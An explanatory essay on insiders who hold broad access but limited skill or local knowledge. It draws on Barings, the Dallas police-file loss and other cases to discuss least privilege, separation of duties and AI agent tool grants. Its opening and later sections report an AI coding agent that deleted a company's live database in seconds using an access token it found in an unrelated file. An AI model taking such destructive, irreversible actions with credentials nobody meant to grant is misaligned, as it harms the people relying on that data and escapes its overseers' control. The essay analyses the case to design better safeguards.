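# Low-competence insiders with broad access: organizational disasters and lessons for AI agent permissions

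## What insiders, permissions and tool grants are

An insider is anyone an organization has given access to its systems, such as an employee or a contractor. By extension, the term includes an AI agent, which is software that lets a language model carry out tasks by operating other programs. Some of the worst failures inside organizations began with insiders who had modest skill, or who were able but lacked one piece of local knowledge, and their broad access made the damage large. According to the government's statement in Hansard (1995), the British merchant bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 under losses of £827 million, which Nick Leeson had run up and hidden while in charge of both the trading and the paperwork at its Singapore futures office. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds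 using an access token from an unrelated file, according to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Leeson concealed his losses deliberately and the agent made a mistake, but both cases raise the question of why the insider was able to do so much.

### Insiders and competence

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone with permission to use an organization's resources, or with knowledge of them, whether now or in the past. The definition therefore covers people who have left. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* divides insider threats into unintentional ones, which include negligence, and intentional ones.

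CISA describes insiders as people. The agency has since updated its insider threat guide, and the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. That is different from an AI agent that holds its own access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that security engineers still treat as a founding text, uses the word "principal" for any entity in a computer system that receives authorizations and can therefore be held accountable for using them. This definition doesn't require the entity to be human, so it can include an AI agent.

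Competence is the ability to do a given task in a given setting, which includes knowing local facts. In these cases, the fact that matters most often is which system is live. Software companies usually keep at least two systems: production, which customers use, and staging, a copy on which developers test changes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab works at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, he argues that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even where the software treats them alike, and that an agent often doesn't. But even an excellent engineer in the first week of a new job may not know which of two identical terminal windows is connected to production, because general skill doesn't supply that fact.

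### Permissions, credentials and scope

A permission, or privilege, is the right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a file or deleting a database. Saltzer and Schroeder use an airline as an example in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of their tutorial. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the whole passenger list. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it has to go through a manager of the right rank.

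A computer cannot see who is making a request, so it requires a credential, a secret such as a password or key that it accepts as proof of authority. The US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *credential*, includes a broader definition, "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". Programs commonly present a token, a long string of characters that works for whoever holds it. The closest equivalent in Saltzer and Schroeder is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use the one object named on it, whereas a token today may give access to everything in a company's account.

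A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources for which it is valid. According to Abdelwahab, Railway issues tokens that cover a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and a customer can limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. Engineers use the term blast radius for the data and systems that one action or credential can damage. The blast radius depends largely on scope, but also on the layout of the systems behind the credential. For example, a backup on the same disk as the original is inside the blast radius of any command that wipes the disk.

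### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial grew out of a 1974 article in which Saltzer listed five design principles drawn from work on Multics, an early multi-user system, according to the history in *Security Design Principles* (2012). The tutorial applies least privilege to "every program and every user of the system". It justifies the principle mainly as protection against accidents rather than malice, because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Least privilege also leaves auditors fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

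Whether least privilege works in practice depends on two other principles on their list. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what is permitted, rather than allowing everything except what is listed as forbidden. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to catch, because a user who lacks a needed permission complains and the administrator fixes it the same day, whereas nobody notices a missing prohibition while everything works. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during maintenance and recovery, when engineers are most tempted to skip the checks.

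They also credit R. Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more secure than a lock with one, because different people can keep the keys, so no single accident or betrayal is enough to open it. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for firing nuclear weapons.

Separation of duties divides sensitive work so that no one person can complete and conceal it alone. Bookkeepers did this long before computers. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, gave the idea its standard form for computer systems. Clark and Wilson argued that the military cared mostly about who could read a secret, while businesses cared more about whether their records were accurate. In their example of a purchase, different people authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize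 payment, so a payment for goods that never arrived leaves a mismatch that the culprit cannot erase. For software, they added the rule that whoever certifies a program for changing the records may not also run it. They acknowledged that collusion defeats the scheme and suggested picking the participants at random to make collusion risky.

Segregation of duties would have separated Leeson's two jobs at Barings. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) records that the official inquiry named it among its lessons for management. Least privilege alone might not have helped, since a badly designed job can legitimately need every permission that its holder abuses. Dividing a process between departments, in turn, does little to stop an engineer with legitimate permission to delete databases from typing the wrong name, unless a colleague has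 to confirm the command. That confirmation is an approval gate, a step at which an action waits until a person or another program permits it.

### How an AI agent gets its authority

An agent, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe it, completes a user's task by calling tools over and over in a loop. A tool may be a web browser, a database query, a file operation or a command line. The language model at the center produces only output such as text, and text deletes nothing. The authority comes from the software around the model, roughly as follows:

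1. The organization that deploys the agent connects tools to the host, the program that runs the model, and supplies credentials for them.
2. The host gives the model the user's task and a description of each tool.
3. The model proposes a call: the name of a tool and the arguments for it, such as the identifier of a file to read or a disk to erase.
4. The host runs the call with some credential. It may first compare the call with a set of rules or wait for a person's approval, or it may do neither.
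5. The target system checks that the credential is valid and covers the operation, and then performs it.
6. The host passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next call.

The weak point lies between the model proposing an action and the target system checking it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who wanted something done, the model that chose the action, the host that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. They separate authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether this request is allowed. They argue that a proper authorization decision would take into account the chain of people and programs behind the call, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope that the user delegated,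 the time and session, and where the instruction came from. A target system that checks only the credential has little of this information. Abdelwahab writes of the PocketOS deletion that "the request was authenticated, and our API honored it", as it would have honored a request from a deployment script. (An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a service.) Security researchers have long called the general problem the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who may have no right to the result.

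A tool grant is everything an agent is permitted to do. It covers the tools the agent can call, the arguments it may give them, the credentials they use and the approvals required. Christodorescu and colleagues give a small example that shows all four. A developer asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or in the developer's browser session. The table shows what a grant limited to those actions might contain, beside a much broader one that would also let the agent post the comment.

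| Part of the tool grant | Fitted to the task | Far wider than the task |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read an issue; add a comment | A command line and a browser |
| Permitted arguments | Issue 745 only | Any command, any address |
| Credentials | A token for commenting on this project, which expires within the hour | The developer's own login |
| Approvals | None, or a glance at the comment before it goes out | None |

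A looser grant is harder to write down in full. An agent with a command line can read files, and if one of them contains an access token, the agent can use that too. A complete inventory of the agent's permissions therefore has to include every credential it can reach, whether or not anyone meant to grant it.

People choose the looser grant partly because the fitted one is hard to specify in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its maker can state the permissions at installation and an analyst can compare them with the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be different. If the developer's next request is to summarize issue 745, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Unless the agent has been granted everything it might ever need, a person or program has to redraw the grant between the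 two requests, when the agent's working memory already holds text from strangers.

### A simple model of expected loss

A rough formula connects skill with access:

*expected loss = number of actions × chance of a damaging error per action × loss each such error can cause*

In a hypothetical example, a person takes 200 actions a day and makes a damaging error once in 10,000 actions. That is 0.02 errors a day, or one every 50 working days. An agent that takes 20,000 actions a day and makes a damaging error once in 100,000 is ten times as reliable per action, but it makes 0.2 errors a day, or one every five days. If each error destroys £100,000 worth of data, the expected loss is £2,000 a day for the person and £20,000 for the agent.

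There are two ways to bring the agent's expected loss down to £2,000. Its developers could improve it until it errs once in a million actions, or the organization using it could cut its permissions until no single error can cost more than £10,000. Written instructions, like greater skill, make errors less frequent but don't limit the loss from each one. A rule in the agent's prompt against destructive commands makes such a command less likely, but the credential still works if the agent issues one. PocketOS had rules of this kind, by Crane's account, and was paying for what Crane considered the best model on the market.

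The hundredfold difference in the number of actions is also an assumption. Abdelwahab reports that agents on Railway move faster and take more turns than people do, but gives no figures. The formula counts only losses, so an organization has to weigh separately the useful work that a tight grant blocks.

The formula assumes that damage is accidental. A malicious insider looks for the most harmful action their access allows and takes it, so the error rate no longer matters and the largest possible loss replaces the typical one. Extra skill may increase the damage.

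It also gives the same average whether errors happen one at a time or all at once. A hundred employees who might misread an ambiguous server name will probably do so on different days. A hundred copies of one model, with the same instructions, could all misread it within the hour, and an organization that can absorb one such loss a week may not survive a hundred at once. A single actor's errors can also cluster. Abdelwahab thinks a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to press on and sometimes makes things worse, but people can press on too, as Leeson did through two and a half years of unauthorized trading.

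The other omission is recovery, which can change the answer a great deal. Soft deletion hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period in which someone can undo the command, so the final loss depends on how soon anyone notices. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay of this kind, but the PocketOS agent sent its command through an interface that had none. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway nevertheless recovered the data and then extended the delay to that interface.

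## How skilled the people behind insider damage were

Case files almost never include a test of the insider's ability, so researchers have to infer skill from job titles, the method used, and sometimes training history or web searches. They know most about people who did harm on purpose, because those cases reach the courts.

### Deliberate damage

The most systematic evidence comes from a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers found cases through news databases, court records and the Secret Service's fraud investigations, and left out accidents. They read the files, interviewed investigators and companies, and answered several hundred questions about each case, working backward from the harm to when the insider first had the idea.

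*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents carried out by 26 insiders in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen were frauds. In 87% of the incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. For example, two credit union employees who were allowed to update credit reports as part of their jobs took money to delete bad entries and invent good ones. The fraud losses exceeded $215,000. Only 23% of the insiders held technical jobs, and 39% didn't know what technical security measures their employer had.

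The project's next study, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), covered 49 incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage an organization or harm a particular person. The incidents came from several sectors, including telecommunications and government. The insiders were mostly technical staff, and 38% were system administrators. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents.

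| | Banking and finance (2004) | Sabotage (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 49 |
| Insiders in technical jobs | 23% | 86% |
| System administrator access | 17% | 57% when hired, and another 33% had other privileged access |
| Simple methods | 87% of cases | 61% of cases |
| Authorized to use the system at the time | 78% | 43% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. Keeney and colleagues counted tricks such as exploiting weak physical security among the simple methods, and they calculated each percentage only from the cases with information on that question. The samples also overlap a little, because both include a fired administrator whose remote access still worked. The banking sample is small enough for a few people to shift the percentages noticeably. Its 23% equals six of 26 people, yet elsewhere Randazzo and colleagues write that only four insiders had technical jobs, and that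 those four committed the four acts of sabotage.

Still, the contrast between the two groups is too large for these problems to explain. Clerks, service staff and professionals committed most of the bank fraud, using the access they had for their jobs. People who ran the computers committed most of the sabotage, and most of them used simple methods too. The damage therefore usually required little skill, but this doesn't show how skilled the people were, since an administrator who deletes a database with one command may be able to do far harder things.

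Insiders who did use real skill could cause enormous damage. One currency trader in the banking study wrote much of his employer's software for recording and auditing trades, and used it to hide losses of more than $600 million. Another insider planted a logic bomb (malicious code set to run at a chosen time) that deleted 10 billion files and affected more than 1,300 servers.

### Errors and misuse in the breach statistics

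The best-known running count of accidents is the yearly report by the telecommunications company Verizon. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 8% of breaches to miscellaneous errors and 3% to privilege misuse, which means abuse of legitimate access. The shares were 12% and 7% in the 2025 edition, and 25% and 8% in the 2024 edition. The newest figures are based on 2025 data, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the sample included over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, so errors accounted for roughly 1,800 breaches and privilege misuse for roughly 660.

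These figures are shares of a total, and over the same editions the share of system intrusion, mostly hacking by outsiders, rose from 36% to 61%. The drop since 2024 therefore doesn't show that employees have become three times as careful. Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only if data reached somebody who should not have had it, so the figures include an employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address but leave out one who wipes the only copy.

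The summary in Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* attributes 12% of the attacks it describes to insiders, including accidents. Ordinary users were involved in 75% of those cases, more often than system administrators. As in the banking study, most of the insiders were not specialists, but neither source measures how good they were at their jobs.

### The Dallas technician

In 2021 a technician in the IT department of Dallas, Texas, whose training is documented in detail, accidentally erased a large archive of police files while moving it between storage systems. The city council hired the law firm Kirkland & Ellis to investigate. The firm's *Report to the City of Dallas March 2021 Data Loss Incident* (2022) puts the initial loss at 23.94 terabytes, of which the city recovered 3.26 and permanently lost 20.68. The City of Dallas' earlier *Report on Data Loss* (2021) gives a similar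 figure of 20.9 terabytes, or 8.26 million files.

The city used a program called Commvault to save money on storage. When nobody had opened a file for a set period (18 months on the main police drive), Commvault moved it to cheaper cloud storage and left a stub, a small placeholder that looks like the file and fetches the original when somebody clicks on it. Cloud bills kept rising, and in 2020 the department decided to bring everything back to servers at City Hall. The technician was supposed to restore each archived file and then copy it. On some servers he didn't finish restoring the files, so he copied millions of stubs without the files behind them.

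He then relied on users to report problems. After 30 days without a complaint, he deleted 17 old server entries and five storage policies from Commvault on March 30 and 31, which caused the program to erase the archives that belonged to them. The 30-day wait probably tested nothing, because the copied stubs could still fetch their files from the old archive until the deletions. The first complaints from the police arrived on April 5.

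Commvault warned him twice that the deletions would destroy data, and anyone deleting a storage policy had to type "erase and reuse media". He told the investigators that he ignored the warnings because he thought they were about the old copy, which he meant to destroy.

He had little training for this work. He had taken a five-day entry-level course in 2018. In 2019 the city's backups stopped running after a firewall change, and a senior manager ordered more training for him. He received it in January 2021, the month he began the migration, and two of the three courses repeated entry-level material. Kirkland & Ellis concluded that he did not know Commvault well enough for his role, and found no evidence of malice.

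The practical harm was smaller than you would expect from the number of terabytes. With one or two minor exceptions, every file the police had identified as possibly lost turned up elsewhere, such as in emails or on officers' own drives. The family violence unit suffered most because it had most consistently saved evidence where it was supposed to. In one murder case, prosecutors couldn't get quick confirmation that the evidence was complete, and the suspect went free on bond.

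### The New Jersey engineer

Daniel Rhyne was a core infrastructure engineer for an industrial company in New Jersey. In November 2023 he locked its administrators out of their own network and demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000. He admitted extortion and intentional damage in April 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty*, 2026) and received 32 months in prison (Townsend, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*, 2026).

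The court papers show that Daniel Rhyne looked up how to do basic Windows administration tasks before the attack. The criminal complaint, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (2024), lists searches from his work laptop ten days before the attack, including one for the command that changes a password. A week after those searches, someone used a virtual machine, a simulated computer hidden on the company's network, to search for ways to delete a domain account, clear the Windows logs and "remotely shutdown a computer using cmd". The FBI traced that machine to Rhyne.

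He didn't need to break in, either, because a company spreadsheet he opened on November 9 contained the password to a domain administrator account. Changes made from such an account can affect every user and computer in an organization. On November 25 the account was used to schedule about 16 tasks. They were set to delete 13 other administrator accounts, change the passwords of 301 users, and change local administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. Further tasks would have shut down dozens of servers from December 3.

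The searches are weak evidence that Rhyne was incompetent. The complaint describes him as the company's expert on hosting virtual machines, and good engineers often look up the exact form of commands, particularly for software outside their specialty. The searches do show that a person unsure of the commands could prepare an attack on more than 3,500 machines within ten days, once he had the right password.

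Hiding the attack was harder, and he did it badly. He used the same password for the hidden machine, the accounts he took over and the mailbox that sent the ransom demand, and he connected to the hidden machine from his own work laptop. Davis Lu wrote malicious code and ran it on his employer's network, causing hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses. He was also caught, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* stresses his technical knowledge.

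### Skill, local knowledge and ill will

A skilled outsider would probably have done better than the technician in Dallas. A Commvault specialist who had never seen the city's network would have known to restore the files before copying them and to check for leftover stubs. The technician lacked skill with the tool, and he could have made the same mistake in any other city that used it.

In 2017, an engineer at GitLab wiped a live database, believing it was the standby copy. The engineer knew how to delete a directory but was wrong about which server the command would run on. Another skilled person in the same position would have been no safer. More database training does little to prevent this sort of error, whether a person or an AI agent makes it. Clear labels help, as does a prompt that makes the user type the name of the system.

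Ill will is a separate problem, and skill and local knowledge make it worse. Rhyne knew where the passwords were. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in the hour after his firing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Before deleting a database, he issued commands to stop other users from changing it. Such people ignore warnings because they intend the damage they are warned about. The remaining defenses are to limit their access and keep copies that they can't reach.

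Real cases mix these categories. The Dallas technician also lacked local knowledge. He didn't know which of his servers still held stubs, but he could have found out by running a report.

### Whether "incompetent" is a verdict of hindsight

Researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and industry would object to the idea of a low-competence insider. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Human Error* (1990) that the person at the controls usually inherits faults that designers and managers built into the system much earlier. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that people's actions generally made sense to them at the time, given what they knew and what they were trying to do. The warnings look obvious to an investigator who already knows the outcome. Calling the person incompetent then ends the inquiry early and leaves the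 badly designed system in place for the next employee.

The Dallas case strongly supports this objection. The city manager, T.C. Broadnax, wrote in a memo that a member of the IT department had made a mistake and lost data while moving files, and that "the appropriate policies and procedures were not followed". The law firm also found that nobody had turned on soft deletion or kept a second copy of the data during the migration, and that no second person had to confirm the deletions. The managers who approved the plan admitted that they didn't understand Commvault well and had relied on the technician, while the colleague who was meant to cover for him had no Commvault training.

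Witnesses disagree about the second copy, which the technician deleted from a data center in Arizona at the start of the migration. He says he told his supervisors that Commvault's sales engineer recommended keeping it, and they told him to delete it anyway. The sales engineer says he did not object to the deletion.

From May to August 2021, the technician went on deleting server entries from Commvault. The city lost nothing this time, because the data either had a backup elsewhere or had never been in the archive. Kirkland & Ellis treat these deletions as a sign that he hadn't grasped how serious the incident was, which seems fair. But if the March deletions had also happened to cause no loss, probably no one would have commissioned a report on his training.

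Competence can be more than a label applied afterward, and the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. The instruction to train him dates from 2019, well before the loss, so at least one manager already saw a gap. He would have misunderstood how archived files move even if no file had disappeared. His misunderstanding also reflects on the managers, who gave the main responsibility for the system to one man with entry-level training.

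An organization can set permissions, though, without deciding who deserves the blame. People will copy the wrong files and dismiss warnings about them, and the organization can estimate in advance how much it would lose when they do. Reason likewise advised building defenses that catch people's errors, since nobody can make people infallible. Dallas fired the technician in October 2021, which removed one person who might repeat the mistake, but the firing did not reduce the power of whoever held the job next. The city has also turned on soft deletion, which protects it from the next technician's errors.

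Somebody had to delete the old archives eventually, so simply withholding the permission would not have worked. Kirkland & Ellis recommend that two people authorize such deletions, but admit this might not have prevented the loss. A second person who knew as little about Commvault as the managers did might well have approved the deletion.

### The insiders nobody counts

All of this evidence comes from incidents that caused damage, so it can show that unskilled people sometimes cause disasters but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many unskilled people there were in total, including those who did no damage, such as a poorly trained technician whose migration went fine.

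In the banking study, 23% of the insiders held technical jobs, but the study's findings don't include the share of the whole workforce that did, so we can't tell whether technical staff are a greater or smaller danger than other employees. If technical staff made up 10% of the workforce in those companies (a figure invented for the example), a technical employee was about 2.7 times as likely as anyone else to end up in the study. If they made up 40% (also invented), a technical employee was less than half as likely. Verizon's 75% for ordinary users has the same weakness, since most organizations have far more ordinary users than administrators.

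Known cases probably make insiders look less skilled than they are, because clumsy insiders are easier to catch. According to both Secret Service studies, their cases may not represent those that organizations kept quiet. Some organizations may also never have noticed the damage. System logs helped to identify the insider in 74% of the banking cases, and an insider who knew how to alter the logs would have been more likely to stay out of the sample. Records of accidents have a different gap, because if a colleague quickly restores a deleted folder, the error enters no database.

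Nine in ten of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. We can't tell from this figure how much such access raises the risk of sabotage, because angry employees without it may have tried and failed without anyone noticing. The case for limiting access has to rest on how individual losses happened. The Dallas technician misunderstood Commvault, but he could not have erased 20 terabytes of police files without permission to delete its archives.

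## When one person both acts and keeps the record

The Dallas technician's mistake was discovered within a week because police officers could no longer open their files. Nick Leeson, however, hid his losses at Barings for more than two and a half years because he also ran the office that recorded his trades. Most accounts of how he did it draw on the official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

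### How a loss disappeared

Leeson joined Barings in London in 1989 as a settlements clerk, processing trades after dealers had made them, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. He moved to Singapore in 1992, and Barings' futures company there began trading on the local exchange, SIMEX, that July. Brown and Steenbeek explain in *Doubling* that the bank saw no need to separate trading from settlement, because the office would only carry out orders for other Barings companies and their clients. Many small brokers in Singapore worked the same way. A High Court judge later found that the arrangement added very little risk, according to a summary of the ruling, Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*. But by early 1993 Leeson was also trading with the bank's own money, and he still handled settlement.

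Barings thought Leeson's authorized trades were safe. They used futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Exchanges in Singapore and Osaka both offered futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, and their prices sometimes differed slightly. In a strategy Barings called switching, Leeson was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one at the same time. However the index moved, a gain on one contract would cancel the loss on the other, and the bank would keep the small price difference.

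On July 3, 1992, Leeson opened error account 88888. Brokers use error accounts for small mistakes, such as buying when the client asked to sell, and normally close the position the same day. Leeson used this one for bets of his own. A loss disappeared roughly as follows:

1. Leeson made an unauthorized trade in account 88888, or moved an unmatched position there from another Barings account. Brown and Steenbeek describe transfers made about thirty seconds before the market closed.
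2. His settlement staff changed the prices in the books. On January 26, 1995, account 88888 bought 16,276 contracts from the switching account at 18,210 on the exchange floor. The staff entered them as several smaller trades at an average of 18,378, according to figures from the official inquiry in *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse. This gave the switching account a fictitious profit of 1.37 billion yen (nearly £9 million) and gave account 88888 a loss of the same size.
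3. London never saw the account in its daily reports. Around July 8, 1992, Leeson had a consultant change the software to leave it out.
4. Before each reporting date, Leeson brought the balance close to zero. In 1992 he recorded a payment that arrived on October 1 as if it had come on September 30. From February 1993 he usually had false entries made at the end of the month and reversed the next day, as Maitland Chambers recount.
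5. The staff shredded the office copy of the account's statements and gave Leeson the other copy, according to Gleeson (1995), in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*.

Leeson later said he hid the first loss as a favor to an inexperienced trader who had made a mistake on a busy day. The Independent's *'Act of kindness' led to Barings' fall* dates that loss to September 1992. However, the Singapore government's inquiry, which Brown and Steenbeek cite, found a transaction in the account on the day it opened and many more within the first month. He may well have protected a colleague in September, but by then he had removed the account from London's reports.

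Changing the prices also made him look like a star. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the inquiry's comparison of what he reported with what happened:

| Period | Profit reported | Actual loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January–February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

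Barings reported a profit of £204.8 million before bonuses and tax for 1994. Including Leeson's losses would have reduced it to £19.8 million, according to *Barings brought down by old-style approach* (Davis, 1995). The bank paid out about half its profits as bonuses, so the managers who should have questioned the Singapore results were earning money from them.

### Why London kept paying

Leeson could falsify the loss in Barings' books, but he still had to give SIMEX cash. A futures exchange requires traders to deposit money, called margin, and to add to it as their positions lose value. At first Leeson used surplus margin that customers had deposited with his office. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, and he began asking Barings in London for dollars without linking them to any particular customer.

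Barings' London office sent the money without checking the requests against Nick Leeson's positions. From November 1994, the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum, split evenly between clients' trades and the bank's own. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, told the inquiry that the even split had made him distrust the figures, but he blamed sloppy bookkeeping. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, discovered that the Singapore staff started with the total they needed and made up a breakdown to match.

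By the end of 1994, Barings in London and Tokyo had sent $354 million to Singapore. They sent another $835 million in the next two months. Managers assumed much of the money was a short-term loan to clients. As of February 24, Barings had supposedly advanced $540 million for clients' positions but had collected only $50 million from them. The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed these advances, according to the government's statement in Hansard.

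Comparing Leeson's reports with records Barings already had would have exposed the fraud, but nobody did so. *Not Just One Man* points out that London could have applied the exchange's margin formula to the positions Leeson reported and found that he was requesting far more money than they required. London also received a separate margin file in which account 88888 still appeared.

In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors described Leeson's double role as "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing checks, and approving the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the banks. Simon Jones, his supervisor in Singapore, told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately, but Leeson kept them all. Senior managers thought there wasn't enough work in Singapore for a full-time risk manager.

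The warning came early enough to save the bank. Leeson lost £93 million in the first half of 1994 (Davis, 1995, *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss*), bringing his cumulative loss to about £116 million by the end of June. The group still had recorded capital of around £350 million at the end of the year, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia.

Later attempts to check Leeson's work relied partly on Leeson himself. When the London office finally wanted the client loan accounts reconciled, it assigned the work to Jones and Leeson, according to Gleeson. On January 11, 1995, SIMEX wrote to complain about a $116 million margin shortfall in account 88888, and Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

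### The final weeks

Hiding the losses had made the bets larger. Leeson sold options on the Nikkei partly because the buyers' payments helped offset the deficit in account 88888. Most were in pairs that made him money if the index stayed near 19,000 but could cost him an unlimited amount if it moved far enough.

Three days after the Kobe earthquake of January 17, 1995, Leeson bought 10,814 Nikkei futures contracts. The index fell by 1,000 points the following Monday, but he kept buying. By February 22 the account held more than 60,000 contracts, all of which would lose money if the index fell further. Barings' managers thought the bank had sold 30,112 more contracts than it had bought on SIMEX, to balance its purchases in Osaka. Competitors could see the Osaka position because that exchange published weekly figures, and many also assumed that Barings had balanced it elsewhere.

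In late January the outside auditors noticed that 7.78 billion yen, about £50 million, was missing. Leeson told them that an American firm owed the money, and forged documents to prove it. In *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank* (1996), Leeson describes making them with scissors, glue and a fax machine. One carried the heading "Nick and Lisa" from his home fax machine, but the auditors accepted his explanation.

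On February 23 Railton and Jones met Leeson about another discrepancy. He left the meeting and fled the country. His colleagues found account 88888 within hours, and Barings went into administration on February 26. The Dutch group ING bought it for £1. Leeson pleaded guilty to two charges in Singapore, and the court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

### Leeson's skill as a trader

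The official inquiry called Leeson's trading methods "very simple", according to Davis. Brown and Steenbeek examined daily prices and trading volumes for the whole period, along with records of his last weeks. They concluded that he had probably followed a doubling strategy, increasing his bet when prices moved against him.

Doubling the bet after each loss can look like talent for a long time. Suppose a gambler with even odds first bets £1 million and doubles the bet after each loss. One win recovers everything and leaves a profit of £1 million. Only a long losing streak ruins the gambler. Ten losses in a row, which happen once in 1,024 attempts, cost £1,023 million. The average profit is zero, but an observer would see the gambler come out ahead in 1,023 attempts out of 1,024. Leeson's falsified books made the impression of talent even more convincing.

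Some evidence is in Leeson's favor. Brown and Steenbeek write that he always recovered his losses until October 1993, and by his own account a rising market had turned a £6 million loss into a profit that July. Doubling was also less foolish for him than for an investor using his own money. He already expected to lose his job if anyone found the account, while Barings would pay for most of any further loss. His choices therefore reflect his incentives as well as his ability, although nothing in his results suggests that he was a gifted trader.

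Leeson's real skill was in settlement, the work he had been doing since 1989. He knew which figures London received, when anyone would look at them, and which entries would change them. But his concealment was incomplete. Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) report in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* that floor traders in the Singapore office knew much of the profitable switching business was fictitious. They worked for Leeson, and there was no independent back office they could tell.

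Jérôme Kerviel of the French bank Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli of the Swiss bank UBS had also worked in the departments that process and check trades before they became traders. Kerviel's bets led to a loss of €4.9 billion in January 2008. He hid them behind 947 fictitious trades, choosing types that nobody would confirm for some time and canceling them before anyone did, according to the bank's own investigation, *Mission Green* (2008). Adoboli lost UBS about $2.3 billion in 2011 and also used false trades with delayed settlement dates to make his bets look balanced. Unlike Leeson, neither man ran the back office. The assistant who recorded Kerviel's trades belonged to a separate division, but entered almost 15% of the fictitious ones and passed on Kerviel's explanations when other departments asked questions. The bank's investigators suspected collusion and left the matter to the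 courts. Even if the assistant was innocent, a separate department provides little protection when it gets its facts from the trader. Staff also accepted Kerviel's answers to 93 alerts too readily, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*.

### Whether the inquiries blamed the trader or the structure

The British inquiry found that Leeson's concealed trading had caused the losses, and that failures of control and confusion among managers had kept them hidden. In the House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1995), Lord Eatwell argued that Barings had suffered from rogue management and rogue regulation as well as a rogue trader, and would not have collapsed without all three.

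Singapore's inspectors were harsher, accusing Peter Norris, who ran the investment bank, and James Bax, its senior manager in Singapore, of playing down the missing £50 million and discouraging an independent investigation. Both men denied it, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*.

When the Singapore company sued its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche, the High Court found them negligent in 2003 but reduced the damages because the company was also at fault. The judge cut them by 50% for the earliest losses and by 80% for those in early 1994. These percentages don't separate Leeson's fault from his managers', because the judge counted his misconduct as part of the company's fault. The judge also decided that the auditors' negligence was no longer causing the losses by the end of April 1994, since London was paying for the trades and should have investigated.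 Similarly, in 2016 a French appeal court in Versailles cut the damages Kerviel owed Société Générale from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

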